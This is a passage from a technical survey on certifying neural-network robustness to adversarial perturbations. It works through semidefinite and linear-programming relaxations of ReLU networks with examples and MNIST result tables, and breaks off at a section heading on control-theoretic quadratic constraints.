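Raghunathan and colleagues use a very small network in their later paper to compare relaxations, and it is simple enough to work through by hand:

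$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2).$$

Each input starts at $0$ and can change by at most $\varepsilon$. If both neurons are on, $f=2x_1$, which is at most $2\varepsilon$. If only one is on, $f$ equals $x_1+x_2$ or $x_1-x_2$, which is also at most $2\varepsilon$. The true maximum is therefore $2\varepsilon$.

With slopes $s_1$ and $s_2$ between 0 and 1, the gradient is $(s_1+s_2,\;s_1-s_2)$. The absolute values of its entries add up to twice the larger slope, which is at most 2. The quadratic bound is therefore $2\varepsilon$, and for this network neither the integral nor the free slopes have loosened it.

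The relaxation does cost something. After the change of variables, the expression to maximise is

$$t_1+\tfrac12\big[s_1(t_1+t_2)+s_2(t_1-t_2)\big].$$

If every variable is 1 or −1, one of the sums $t_1+t_2$ and $t_1-t_2$ is zero and the other is 2 or −2. The bracket is then at most 2 and the whole expression at most 2. The relaxation replaces the numbers with vectors of length at most 1, and their products with dot products. (The constant 1 becomes a vector too, and $t_1$ can point the same way, which keeps the first term at 1.) But now $t_2$ can be at right angles to $t_1$. Both $t_1+t_2$ and $t_1-t_2$ then have length $\sqrt2$, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ can line up with them, so the bracket rises to $2\sqrt2$. No arrangement does better, because the squared lengths of $t_1+t_2$ and $t_1-t_2$ add up to at most 4. The semidefinite bound is

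$$(1+\sqrt2)\,\varepsilon\approx2.41\,\varepsilon .$$

The product of layer norms from the 2013 paper gives a looser bound. A change of $\varepsilon$ in each of $d$ inputs can have $\ell_2$ length $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, so the bound is $\varepsilon\sqrt d\,\|W\|\,\|v\|_2$. Here $\sqrt d$, $\|W\|$ and $\|v\|_2$ all equal $\sqrt2$, which gives $2.83\,\varepsilon$. Weight decay controls the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared weights, and using it in place of $\|W\|$ gives $4\varepsilon$.

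Wang and colleagues show that the relaxation, which Raghunathan and colleagues presented as a heuristic, has a guarantee. The semidefinite value is never more than 1.783 times the maximum of the quadratic problem, by an inequality that Grothendieck proved in 1956. In the two-neuron example the ratio is 1.21. On an MNIST network with 16 hidden units, Wang and colleagues could try every on-off pattern, and the exact maximum for one of the ten class scores was 175.2. The semidefinite value was 185.2, or 6% higher, while the product of norms was 578.5. With 256 units, the semidefinite value was 425 and the product of norms was 2,697.

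If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a better factor for this kind of quadratic problem. The guarantee doesn't cover the looseness introduced before the relaxation, which has no fixed limit. It arises because we assume the steepest slope along the whole path and allow patterns of slopes that no image near $x$ can produce. For example, if all the hidden neurons stay off near an image, $g$ doesn't change there, but $S$ is no smaller.

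### Turning the certificate into a training objective

Raghunathan and colleagues wanted to train the network so that $S$ would be small. Adding $S$ to the loss is simple on paper, but each training step would then need the solution of a semidefinite program. The dual avoids this. Take any non-negative weights $c_i$, one for each row of $P$, and let $D$ be the number of rows. Then

$$\langle M,P\rangle=\langle M-\mathrm{diag}(c),P\rangle+\sum_ic_iP_{ii}\;\le\;D\,\lambda^+\big(M-\mathrm{diag}(c)\big)+\sum_ic_i ,$$

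where $\lambda^+$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, or zero if that eigenvalue is negative. The sum of the $c_iP_{ii}$ is at most the sum of the $c_i$ because no diagonal entry of $P$ exceeds 1. For the same reason the diagonal of $P$ adds up to at most $D$, and for a positive semidefinite $P$ the other term cannot exceed the largest eigenvalue times that total.

The eigenvalue term corrects for weights $c$ that fail the matrix condition, as in the three-variable example. Adding $\lambda^+$ to each of the $D$ weights satisfies the condition and increases the bound by $D\lambda^+$. Any choice of $c$ therefore gives a valid bound.

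The two-neuron network has $D=5$. If all the weights are zero, the largest eigenvalue of $M$ is $\sqrt6$, and the bound is $\tfrac14\times5\sqrt6\,\varepsilon\approx3.06\,\varepsilon$. The weights $2,\ 2+\sqrt2,\ \sqrt2,\ \sqrt2,\ \sqrt2$ satisfy the matrix condition without any correction. Their sum is $4+4\sqrt2$, and a quarter of this is again $1+\sqrt2$, so these weights are the best possible.

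Training adjusts the network's weights and the dual weights together. The objective is

$$\min_{W,V,c}\;\sum_n\mathrm{loss}(x_n,y_n)+\sum_{i\ne j}\mu_{ij}\Big[D\,\lambda^+\big(M_{ij}-\mathrm{diag}(c_{ij})\big)+\mathbf 1^\top\max(c_{ij},0)\Big],$$

where $V$ holds the weights of the output layer and $\mu_{ij}$ sets how strongly training penalises the pair of classes $i$ and $j$. To lower an eigenvalue by gradient descent, one needs only the eigenvector that belongs to it. The Lanczos algorithm, an iterative method that mostly multiplies the matrix by vectors, finds this eigenvector quickly. A full step would need 45 of them. Raghunathan and colleagues instead picked one class at random in each step and treated only its nine pairs.

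With equal penalties, the same few pairs of classes repeatedly determined whether an image had a certificate. The researchers therefore set each penalty in proportion to how often its pair determined the result, and updated the penalties every 20 passes through the data. This lowered both the certified error and the error under PGD.

Because every $c$ is valid, the training run produces a certificate for the current network at every step, without a solver. These certificates were almost as good as the ones from solving the semidefinite programs completely. (Lanczos approaches the largest eigenvalue from below, so a strictly rigorous certificate needs a small allowance for numerical error.)

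Raghunathan and colleagues also have a more general reason to train on a certificate instead of an attack. The loss under attack is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and it is too low when the attack misses the most damaging perturbation. Training can therefore drift towards networks that defeat the attack without being robust, as happened with fast-gradient training. A certificate gives an upper bound, which is too high when it is loose, so training tends to avoid networks with loose bounds. These may include networks that are robust but hard to certify.

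### Results on MNIST

They trained five networks, each with 500 hidden neurons: one in the ordinary way, one with a penalty on the Frobenius norm, one with a penalty on the spectral norm, one against PGD attacks, and one, which they call SDP-NN, with the semidefinite objective. More hidden neurons did not improve accuracy much.

SDP-NN misclassified 4.2% of the unaltered test digits. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, a PGD attack with five random restarts raised the error to about 15%, and the certified error was 35%. The networks with norm penalties had an error above 35% under PGD alone.

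The semidefinite bound was tighter than both norm bounds on all five networks, but on most of them it was too loose to be useful. The PGD-trained network had an error of only 11% under PGD, but its semidefinite bound was far higher. The bound was fairly tight on the network trained with a Frobenius penalty, but that network was easy to attack. Only SDP-NN was fairly robust and had a bound tight enough to certify it.

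A later relaxation by Raghunathan and colleagues certified SDP-NN at 20% on a sample of 1,000 test digits, so most of the gap between the network's 15% and 35% was slack in the original certificate.

Mądry and colleagues' convolutional network did much better in attack tests, with an error of 11% at a limit three times as large. To find out why, Raghunathan and colleagues compared SDP-NN with their own PGD-trained network, which has the same layout. The two differ by only about five percentage points under PGD, so they attribute most of SDP-NN's disadvantage to its single hidden layer. This is a reasonable conclusion about resistance to attack, but it doesn't explain the certified error bound of 35%, which depends on how tight the certificate is.

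### Wong and Kolter's linear-programming method

At about the same time, Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, developed another certificate that a network can be trained on. They start from the LP relaxation, which replaces each ReLU with a triangle. If the input $a$ of a neuron lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$ for all permitted images, its output $b$ must satisfy

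$$b\ge0,\qquad b\ge a,\qquad b\le\frac{u\,(a-l)}{u-l}.$$

If the input can't change sign, no relaxation is needed. Solving the resulting linear program for every image and every wrong class would be far too slow for training, so Wong and Kolter also use the dual. They show that a single backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network can compute a dual solution.

For one hidden layer, the result looks much like the gradient bound. Give each neuron a fixed slope $d_i$, which is 0 if it is always off, 1 if it is always on, and $u_i/(u_i-l_i)$ if it is undecided. Leaving out the added constants,

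$$g(x+\delta)\le v^\top\mathrm{diag}(d)\,Wx+\varepsilon\,\|W^\top\mathrm{diag}(v)\,d\|_1+\sum_{i\text{ undecided},\;v_i>0}v_i\,d_i\,|l_i| .$$

The semidefinite method searches for the worst slopes, whereas this formula uses one set of slopes and adds a penalty for undecided neurons. The formula also depends on the image, through $l_i$ and $u_i$.

In the two-neuron network, which method gives the tighter bound depends on the input. Around $(0,0)$, each neuron can be on or off, with $l=-2\varepsilon$, $u=2\varepsilon$ and slope ½. The middle term is $\varepsilon$ and each neuron adds another $\varepsilon$, so the linear-programming bound is $3\varepsilon$, looser than the semidefinite bound of $2.41\,\varepsilon$. Around $(10,0)$ with $\varepsilon=1$, both neurons are always on. The linear-programming bound on the increase is exactly 2, while the semidefinite bound is still 2.41. Around $(-10,0)$,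 both neurons are always off and the output cannot change. The linear-programming bound is 0, but the semidefinite bound is again 2.41.

Wong and Kolter supplied a network with the same layout as SDP-NN, trained on their own bound. The table compares the two at $\varepsilon=0.1$.

| Network | Error under PGD | Certified error, semidefinite bound | Certified error, linear-programming bound |
|---|---|---|---|
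| Trained on the semidefinite bound (SDP-NN) | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Trained on the linear-programming bound | 22% | 93% | 26% |

Wong and Kolter's network has a lower certified error, but SDP-NN has a lower error under attack. Neither is clearly more robust, because each network's true worst-case error could lie anywhere between its two figures.

Each method certifies almost nothing on the other's network, although both networks are reasonably robust. In their later paper, Raghunathan and colleagues attribute this to differences in the networks that the two training methods produce. The linear-programming bound is tight when few neurons can switch between on and off, and training on it produces such networks. For a typical image, about 20% of the hidden neurons can switch in Wong and Kolter's network, compared with about 75% in SDP-NN, where the slack that the bound adds for these neurons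 exceeds the margin. The semidefinite bound covers the gradient over the entire input space, but Wong and Kolter's training flattens the network only near the training images.

Both teams considered the two bounds complementary and suggested combining them. One simple way is to accept an image if either method certifies it, although on SDP-NN the linear-programming bound could add at most 1% of the images. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki and colleagues (2026) run a fast linear-programming check first and a semidefinite one only on the images that remain. In one test on a network trained with the semidefinite objective, this cut the total time from 156 minutes to 72.

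Wong and Kolter also use certificates to detect attacks on new images, whose correct labels are unknown. They try to certify that the network gives the same label to every image within $\varepsilon$ of the one it received. If they succeed, the image cannot be an adversarial example made by changing a correctly classified image by at most $\varepsilon$. The test therefore misses no such example, but it also flags harmless images that it cannot certify.

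### Deeper networks

The main advantage of the linear-programming method was that it also worked for convolutional networks with several layers. It computes the ranges $l$ and $u$ one layer at a time, using the same backward pass. Wong and Kolter trained an MNIST network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and compared it with an ordinary network of the same kind. Each pixel could again change by at most 0.1.

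| Training | Error without attack | Error under PGD | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| On the linear-programming bound | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |

This was a far stronger guarantee than SDP-NN's 35%, and it reduced ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point. The bound is also fairly tight, since Tjeng and colleagues' exact solver found a worst-case error of 4.38% on the same network. Training took about five hours on one graphics card, between 100 and 1,000 times as long as ordinary training. Accuracy fell much more on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, where the error without an attack rose from 9.4% to 21.7% and the certified error was 34.5%.

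Later training methods have improved well beyond both results on MNIST. In *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026), networks trained with three such methods have certified errors of 12% to 17% on 300 test digits at a limit of 0.2, twice the limit used for SDP-NN. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) finds that several well-tuned methods now perform almost equally well at 0.3, and takes this as a sign that they have probably reached a performance barrier on that benchmark.

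The gradient method in its original form does not extend to networks with more than one hidden layer. With one hidden layer, each term of the gradient bound is a product of two unknowns, a pixel sign and a slope, so the problem is quadratic. Each additional hidden layer adds another slope to the product, but the matrix $P$ contains only products of two unknowns. Raghunathan and colleagues' next relaxation, published in November 2018, avoided this problem by leaving out the gradient and writing the ReLUs themselves as quadratic constraints.

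## The semidefinite relaxation of ReLU networks, November 2018

The second relaxation by Raghunathan and colleagues involves only products of two unknowns, however many layers the network has, because each ReLU connects a neuron only to the layer before it. The new bound also takes the particular image into account, unlike the gradient bound.

### A ReLU as quadratic constraints

The output $z=\max(x,0)$ is the only number that satisfies

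$$z\ge0,\qquad z\ge x,\qquad z(z-x)=0 .$$

The equation forces $z$ to be either 0 or $x$, and the two inequalities leave only the larger, so the constraints so far describe the ReLU exactly. If $x=-3$, for example, the equation permits 0 and −3, and $z\ge0$ rules out −3.

The limits on a pixel, $l\le x\le u$, are also equivalent to the quadratic inequality $(x-l)(x-u)\le0$, which rearranges to $x^2\le(l+u)x-lu$. This form is useful because lifting turns $x$ and $x^2$ into separate entries of a matrix, and the inequality stops the $x^2$ entry from growing far beyond the square of the $x$ entry.

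Take a network with $d$ pixels and one hidden layer of $m$ neurons with weights $W$. Let $c$ be the difference between the weights that the wrong class and the correct class give to the hidden neurons. The largest lead the attacker can give the wrong class is

$$\max_{x,z}\;c^\top z\quad\text{with}\quad z\ge0,\;\; z\ge Wx,\;\; z_i^2=z_i(Wx)_i,\;\; x_j^2\le(l_j+u_j)x_j-l_ju_j .$$

This is the original problem in other words, and just as hard. To relax it, put the number 1, the pixels and the neurons into one vector $v=(1,x,z)$ and form $P=vv^\top$. Write $P[x]$ for the entries of $P$ that hold the pixels, $P[xz^\top]$ for the block of products of pixels and neurons, and so on. The program becomes

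$$\begin{aligned}\max_P\;\;&c^\top P[z]\\ \text{with}\;\;&P[z]\ge0,\quad P[z]\ge W P[x],\quad \mathrm{diag}\,P[zz^\top]=\mathrm{diag}\big(W P[xz^\top]\big),\\ &\mathrm{diag}\,P[xx^\top]\le(l+u)\odot P[x]-l\odot u,\\ &P[1]=1,\quad P\succeq0 .\end{aligned}$$

Here $\mathrm{diag}$ takes the diagonal of a matrix and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. All the constraints are linear in $P$ except the last. The relaxation omits only the requirement that $P$ have rank one, so its maximum is an upper bound on the true lead.

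### What the relaxation does to one neuron

As in the three-variable example, the entries of a positive semidefinite matrix are dot products of vectors. Let $e$ be the unit vector that stands for the number 1, and let $\vec x$ and $\vec z$ stand for a neuron's input and output. The value of $x$ in the relaxed solution is then $\vec x\cdot e$. In a genuine solution all the vectors lie along $e$, but in a relaxed one they can point in other directions.

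The ReLU equation becomes $\vec z\cdot(\vec z-\vec x)=0$, so $\vec z$ is at right angles to $\vec z-\vec x$. The tip of $\vec z$ therefore lies on the sphere that has $\vec x$ as a diameter. The sphere has its centre at $\vec x/2$ and radius $\|\vec x\|/2$, so its furthest point in the direction of $e$ gives

$$\vec z\cdot e\;\le\;\tfrac12\big(\vec x\cdot e+\|\vec x\|\big).$$

If $\vec x$ lies along $e$, the right-hand side is exactly $\max(x,0)$. Otherwise, $\|\vec x\|$ is greater than $|\vec x\cdot e|$, and the bound exceeds the true output by half the difference. The quadratic form of the input limits keeps this difference small by capping $\|\vec x\|^2$ at $(l+u)(\vec x\cdot e)-lu$.

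For the same neuron, the triangle of the LP relaxation has corners at $(l,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(u,u)$. It is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the ReLU between $l$ and $u$, so no convex relaxation of a single neuron can be tighter. The semidefinite relaxation replaces the triangle's upper edge with the curve $\tfrac12\big(x+\sqrt{(l+u)x-lu}\big)$, which has the same endpoints and never falls below the edge. With $l=-1$ and $u=3$, an input of 0 allows an output of up to 0.75 in the LP and 0.87 in the SDP. With $l=-9$ and $u=1$, the SDP allows an output of up to 1.56, although the neuron's output can't exceed 1. If $l=-u$, the curve is straight and the two relaxations agree.

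### Two neurons that share their inputs

The advantage of the SDP appears only when there are several neurons. Raghunathan and colleagues show this with the two-neuron network from before,

$$z_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad z_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),$$

where each input lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ and the attacker wants to maximise $z_1+z_2$. The true maximum is $2\varepsilon$.

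The LP bound of $3\varepsilon$ from before follows from the upper edges of the two triangles, $z_1\le\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)+\varepsilon$ and $z_2\le\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)+\varepsilon$, which add up to $x_1+2\varepsilon$.

For the SDP, let $p$ be the length of $\vec z_1+\vec z_2$ and $q$ the length of $\vec z_1-\vec z_2$. The ReLU equations are $\|\vec z_1\|^2=\vec z_1\cdot(\vec x_1+\vec x_2)$ and $\|\vec z_2\|^2=\vec z_2\cdot(\vec x_1-\vec x_2)$. Adding them and collecting the terms with $\vec x_1$ and $\vec x_2$ gives

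$$\|\vec z_1\|^2+\|\vec z_2\|^2=\vec x_1\cdot(\vec z_1+\vec z_2)+\vec x_2\cdot(\vec z_1-\vec z_2)\le\varepsilon\,(p+q),$$

because neither input vector is longer than $\varepsilon$. The left-hand side equals $\tfrac12(p^2+q^2)$, so $p^2+q^2\le2\varepsilon(p+q)$, or

$$(p-\varepsilon)^2+(q-\varepsilon)^2\le2\varepsilon^2 .$$

The point $(p,q)$ therefore lies in a disc of radius $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$ around $(\varepsilon,\varepsilon)$, so $p$ is at most $(1+\sqrt2)\,\varepsilon\approx2.41\,\varepsilon$. The objective is the component of $\vec z_1+\vec z_2$ along $e$, which can't exceed $p$. The relaxation reaches $(1+\sqrt2)\,\varepsilon$ when $\vec x_1=\varepsilon e$ and $\vec x_2$ has length $\varepsilon$ and is perpendicular to $e$, so this is exactly the SDP bound.

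The disc also shows where the slack comes from. If $x_1=\varepsilon$ and $x_2$ runs from 0 to $\varepsilon$, the real network has $p=2\varepsilon$ and $q=2x_2$. These points form a chord of the disc. The relaxation also allows points on the arc beyond the chord, where $p$ reaches $2.41\,\varepsilon$.

The SDP's single matrix does better than the LP's two triangles because both neurons depend on the same two vectors, so a choice that creates slack in one removes it from the other. For example, when both inputs are fixed at $\varepsilon/2$, the real outputs are $z_1=\varepsilon$ and $z_2=0$. The LP allows $z_1$ to reach $1.5\,\varepsilon$ and $z_2$ to reach $\varepsilon$ at the same time. In the SDP, $z_1$ can also reach $1.5\,\varepsilon$, but only if $\vec x_1$ and $\vec x_2$ are the same vector, in which case $\vec x_1-\vec x_2$ and $z_2$ are both zero. For $z_2$ to reach its maximum of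 $0.87\,\varepsilon$, the two vectors must lean in opposite directions. Their sum then lies along $e$, which forces $z_1$ to its true value.

The next table gives the largest increase in the output under each of the three relaxations for $\varepsilon=1$, at the three inputs used earlier to compare the gradient and LP bounds.

| Starting input | True maximum | Gradient SDP | SDP on the ReLUs | LP |
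|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), neurons can switch | 2 | 2.41 | 2.41 | 3 |
| (10, 0), both always on | 2 | 2.41 | 2.05 | 2 |
| (−10, 0), both always off | 0 | 2.41 | 0.10 | 0 |

When no neuron can switch between on and off, the LP gives the exact answer and the new SDP nearly does. Setting $z=Wx$ for neurons known to be always on and $z=0$ for those known to be always off removes the SDP's remaining slack.

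### The gap on random networks

In the two-neuron network, the LP bound is about a quarter larger than the SDP bound. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the gap can grow with the size of the network. They take a hidden layer whose weights are each chosen at random to be 1 or −1, start from an input of zero with $\varepsilon=1$, and maximise the sum of the $m$ neurons.

The input to each neuron ranges from $-d$ to $d$. At $x=0$ the real output is 0, but the triangle permits $d/2$. All the neurons can take this value at the same time, so the LP bound is at least $md/2$.

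In the SDP, the ReLU equations limit the total squared length of the output vectors. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\sum_i\|\vec z_i\|^2=\sum_i\vec z_i\cdot(W\vec x)_i\;\le\;\Big(\sum_i\|\vec z_i\|^2\Big)^{1/2}\|W\|\sqrt d ,$$

so the square root of the total is at most $\|W\|\sqrt d$. The sum of $m$ values is at most $\sqrt m$ times that, which makes the SDP bound at most $\sqrt{md}\,\|W\|$. With probability at least $1-e^{-(m+d)}$, the norm of a random sign matrix is at most a constant times $\sqrt m+\sqrt d$. The SDP bound is therefore of order $m\sqrt d+d\sqrt m$. With 784 pixels and 500 neurons, the LP bound is at least 196,000, and the SDP bound is at most about 31,500 if we take $\|W\|$ to be $\sqrt m+\sqrt d$.

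The SDP bound has the right order of magnitude here. Choosing the signs of the inputs at random already makes the neurons add up to about $0.4\,m\sqrt d$, and matching the signs to the column sums of $W$ makes them add up to at least about $0.8\,d\sqrt m$.

However, the product of layer norms from the 2013 paper also gives $\sqrt{md}\,\|W\|$ for this network. The theorem needs only this bound, so it mainly shows a weakness of the LP. When every neuron can switch and each has many inputs, the LP adds up $m$ separate worst cases that no single input can produce at once. Trained networks don't have random weights, so the size of the gap on them has to be measured by experiment.

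### When the relaxation is exact

The relaxation is exact when the best matrix $P$ has rank one, which means that all the vectors lie along $e$. Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, worked out when this happens for a modified attack. Instead of only making a wrong class win, the attacker wants to bring the network's hidden output within a distance $\rho$ of a chosen target $\hat z$, with the smallest possible $\ell_2$ change to the input $\hat x$:

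$$\min_x\|x-\hat x\|\quad\text{with}\quad\|\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)-\hat z\|\le\rho .$$

For one neuron, Zhang determines exactly when the relaxation is tight. Suppose the input is −1 and the target is 1. With $\rho=0.4$, the attacker must raise the input to 0.6, a distance of 1.6, and the relaxation also gives 1.6. With $\rho=0.8$, the input must reach 0.2, a distance of 1.2, but the relaxation gives only 1.04. In this example, the relaxation is loose for $0.5 \le \rho < 1$. Zhang interprets the relaxation geometrically as projecting a point onto a hyperbola, and it is tight when the nearest point lies on the hyperbola's axis.

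For a hidden layer with many neurons, the relaxation is exact if the original input already meets the target, in which case the answer is zero. It is also exact if

$$\rho<\frac{\hat z_{\min}}{2(1+\kappa)}\quad\text{and}\quad\|W\hat x-\hat z\|_\infty<\frac{\hat z_{\min}^2}{2\rho\kappa},\qquad \kappa=\|W\|^2\,\|(WW^\top)^{-1}\|_\infty ,$$

where $\hat z_{\min}$ is the smallest entry of the target. Zhang calls these assumptions mild. They require every neuron to be on in the target, and $WW^\top$ to have an inverse, which is impossible if the layer has more neurons than inputs.

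The theorem is consistent with the two-neuron example, where one hidden layer gave 2.41 instead of 2. An ordinary attack succeeds as soon as the wrong class scores higher than the correct one. This corresponds to Zhang's problem with an infinitely distant target and an infinite tolerance, and in that limit the relaxation is usually loose.

Others have since found more cases where a semidefinite relaxation is exact, all for a single layer. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025), in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, study a closely related relaxation from control theory. If the inputs lie in a box, as they do under a per-pixel limit, their proof requires a diagonal weight matrix, so each neuron takes one pixel as input and no two neurons share a pixel. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026) allows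 neurons to share inputs in separate pairs, but it uses a larger relaxation, which also contains products of up to four variables, and needs a further condition on the objective. Both structures are far simpler than a hidden layer in which every neuron takes every pixel as input.

### Several hidden layers

To handle a deeper network, Raghunathan and colleagues put every layer into the same vector, $v=(1,x^0,x^1,\dots,x^L)$, and repeat the constraints for each layer $i$ from 1 to $L$:

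$$\begin{aligned}&P[x^i]\ge0,\qquad P[x^i]\ge W^{i-1}P[x^{i-1}],\\ &\mathrm{diag}\,P[x^i(x^i)^\top]=\mathrm{diag}\big(W^{i-1}P[x^{i-1}(x^i)^\top]\big),\\ &\mathrm{diag}\,P[x^{i-1}(x^{i-1})^\top]\le(l^{i-1}+u^{i-1})\odot P[x^{i-1}]-l^{i-1}\odot u^{i-1}.\end{aligned}$$

A single condition $P\succeq0$ ties all the layers together. The attacker's limit on each pixel supplies $l^0$ and $u^0$, but the last line also needs limits on the neurons in every hidden layer except the final one. Raghunathan and colleagues compute these by interval arithmetic, one neuron at a time. If a neuron has weights 2 and −1 on two inputs between 0 and 1, its weighted sum lies between −1 and 2, so its output lies between 0 and 2. (Their printed formula omits the final ReLU. For a neuron that is always off, it would exclude the true output of 0.)

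These limits are redundant in the exact problem, because the limits on the pixels already determine what values each neuron can take. But without the neuron limits, the relaxation gave no certificate for more than 90% of the test images.

The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x))$, which Zhang uses as an example, shows why. The second ReLU has no effect because the first output is never negative. Suppose $x$ ranges from −1 to 1, and consider the relaxed solutions in which $x$ has the value 0. The vector $\vec x$ can still have length 1, at right angles to $e$. Each ReLU equation allows the vector to turn by any angle $\varphi$ towards $e$ if it shrinks by a factor of $\cos\varphi$. With one ReLU, a turn of 45 degrees gives the largest output, $\cos^2 45^\circ=0.5$. With two, two turns of 30 degrees give $\cos^3 30^\circ\approx0.65$. More layers allow the vector to turn in smaller steps,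 which shrink it less overall, so ten ReLUs allow an output of 0.89. The real output is 0 in every case.

If we limit the first neuron of the two-ReLU chain to between 0 and 1, its squared length can't exceed its value. The output then falls from 0.65 to 0.60, which reduces the slack but doesn't remove it.

Zhang tested the effect of depth on a convolutional network for MNIST, using the output for one image as the target and another image as the starting point. The relaxation was exact in 100% of cases for the first layer alone and in 0% for two or more layers. Since the relaxation is loose for the modified attack, it is generally loose for the ordinary one too, but a loose bound can still certify an image.

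### Results on three MNIST networks

Raghunathan and colleagues tested the relaxation on three networks, none of which had been trained with it. SDP-NN and Wong and Kolter's network, here called LP-NN, come from the January comparison. The third, PGD-NN, has four layers of weights, with hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons, and was trained against PGD attacks of size 0.3. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, the table gives the share of 1,000 random test digits that the attack caused each network to misclassify, and the share that each method failed to certify.

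| | SDP-NN | LP-NN | PGD-NN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error under PGD | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| Certified error, SDP on the ReLUs | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Certified error, LP | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| Certified error, gradient SDP | 35% | 93% | not applicable |

(Some of the January paper's figures for the first two networks were slightly different.)

The result for PGD-NN is the most important. Adversarial training had produced networks that resisted known attacks, but the convex relaxations available until then could certify them only against very small perturbations. The SDP proves that PGD-NN classifies at least 82% of these digits correctly under any permitted perturbation, even though the network's training did not take the SDP into account. On LP-NN, the SDP also does slightly better than the bound that the network was trained to keep small.

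The comparison with the LP on PGD-NN depends on the limits for the hidden neurons. Both methods used interval arithmetic to compute these limits, which is fair, but an LP can compute tighter ones, so 100% is not the best result possible with an LP on this network.

Half of PGD-NN's certified error still comes from digits on which the attack failed. To look into such cases, Raghunathan and colleagues measured how far each digit was from being misclassified after a PGD attack. The average margin was 4.5 for digits with a certificate and 1.2 for those without. They suggest that a stronger attack might succeed on many of the digits without a certificate. It might, but a loose bound would also fail first on the digits with the smallest margins, so we can't tell from the margins which explanation is right.

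The main drawback is the solving time. One input took about 25 minutes on a four-core processor, compared with about 5 minutes for the LP, so certifying all 10,000 MNIST test digits would take nearly six months on that machine. The matrix for PGD-NN has 1,135 rows. In principle the same program also applies to convolutional networks, which can be written as large fully connected ones, but standard solvers couldn't handle the much larger matrices this would require. Faster solvers came later.

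### The limit on methods that treat neurons separately

The LP's poor results could have been due to shortcuts, since the fast methods of the time didn't fully solve the linear program. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* by solving it fully. They showed that the existing LP-based methods for ReLU networks all approximate one linear program, in which every neuron has its triangle and the limits $l$ and $u$ are the tightest that can be derived from the triangles, and that no method of this family can give tighter bounds than that program.

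Salman and colleagues also prove that the best bound is the same if one keeps the ReLUs exact instead of relaxing them and takes the dual of the original problem, with a weight on each equation that links one layer to the next. This result doesn't apply to the semidefinite dual, because it also puts weights on quadratic constraints.

Solving the full program requires two linear programs for every hidden neuron and then one for every wrong class. Salman and colleagues' experiments used more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 processors. The table shows three MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. A range means the exact solver reached its one-hour limit on some images.

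| Training | $\varepsilon$ | Error under PGD | Exact solver | Best possible LP | Wong and Kolter's fast LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Against PGD | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| On the LP bound | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

Solving the program completely lowers the certified error by about ten percentage points on the first two networks, but leaves it far above what the exact solver could prove. So most of the slack comes from the triangles, not the shortcuts. For MNIST networks with ordinary or PGD training, the certified distances were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the perturbations PGD found, though this test covered only ten images.

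Another row of their results allows a rough comparison with the SDP. The row is labelled as a PGD-trained network with 500 hidden neurons, but its PGD and exact-solver figures are identical to those Tjeng and colleagues reported for SDP-NN, so the network is probably SDP-NN. The best LP has a certified error of 60% on it, compared with 20% for the SDP. Raghunathan and colleagues' own LP gave 97% on SDP-NN, so the two groups' set-ups must have differed.

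Salman and colleagues think relaxations subject to the barrier can still be useful, because the triangles are nearly tight for a network trained on an LP bound, and even a loose relaxation can be a good training objective. They say the barrier doesn't apply to the SDP because the SDP accounts for how the neurons within a layer interact. They also note that neither relaxation is always tighter, since the LP can be tighter when a layer has only one neuron. They don't know how to extend the SDP to operations such as max-pooling.

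The barrier also depends on what information the relaxation of a single neuron uses. The triangle relates a neuron's output only to its weighted sum. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) also uses the individual inputs. Its fast algorithm still treats one neuron at a time, but it does better than the best possible method based on triangles. In the two-neuron network, $x_1$ is at most $\varepsilon$, so $z_1\le\varepsilon+x_2$ and $z_2\le\varepsilon-x_2$ for every permitted input. Neither inequality follows from the triangles. Adding them gives $z_1+z_2\le2\varepsilon$, which is exact and improves on the SDP's bound of $2.41\,\varepsilon$.

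## Quadratic constraints from control theory: DeepSDP and LipSDP

Semidefinite programs for neural networks have a second origin, in control theory. Control engineers often have to prove that a machine stays stable even though one of its parts, such as a motor with limited force, is nonlinear or only roughly known. The usual approach in robust control is to replace the part's exact behaviour with quadratic inequalities that its input and output always satisfy. Anything the engineers can prove from these inequalities alone also holds for the actual part.

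Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, did the same with activation functions. They were concerned about slightly altered images and about networks in self-driving vehicles and aircraft collision avoidance. In these vehicles and aircraft, a network often works in a feedback loop, where its output affects its next input. A small disturbance can then have a large effect over time, as Fazlyab and colleagues point out in their later tutorial.

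### Constraints for the inputs and the neurons

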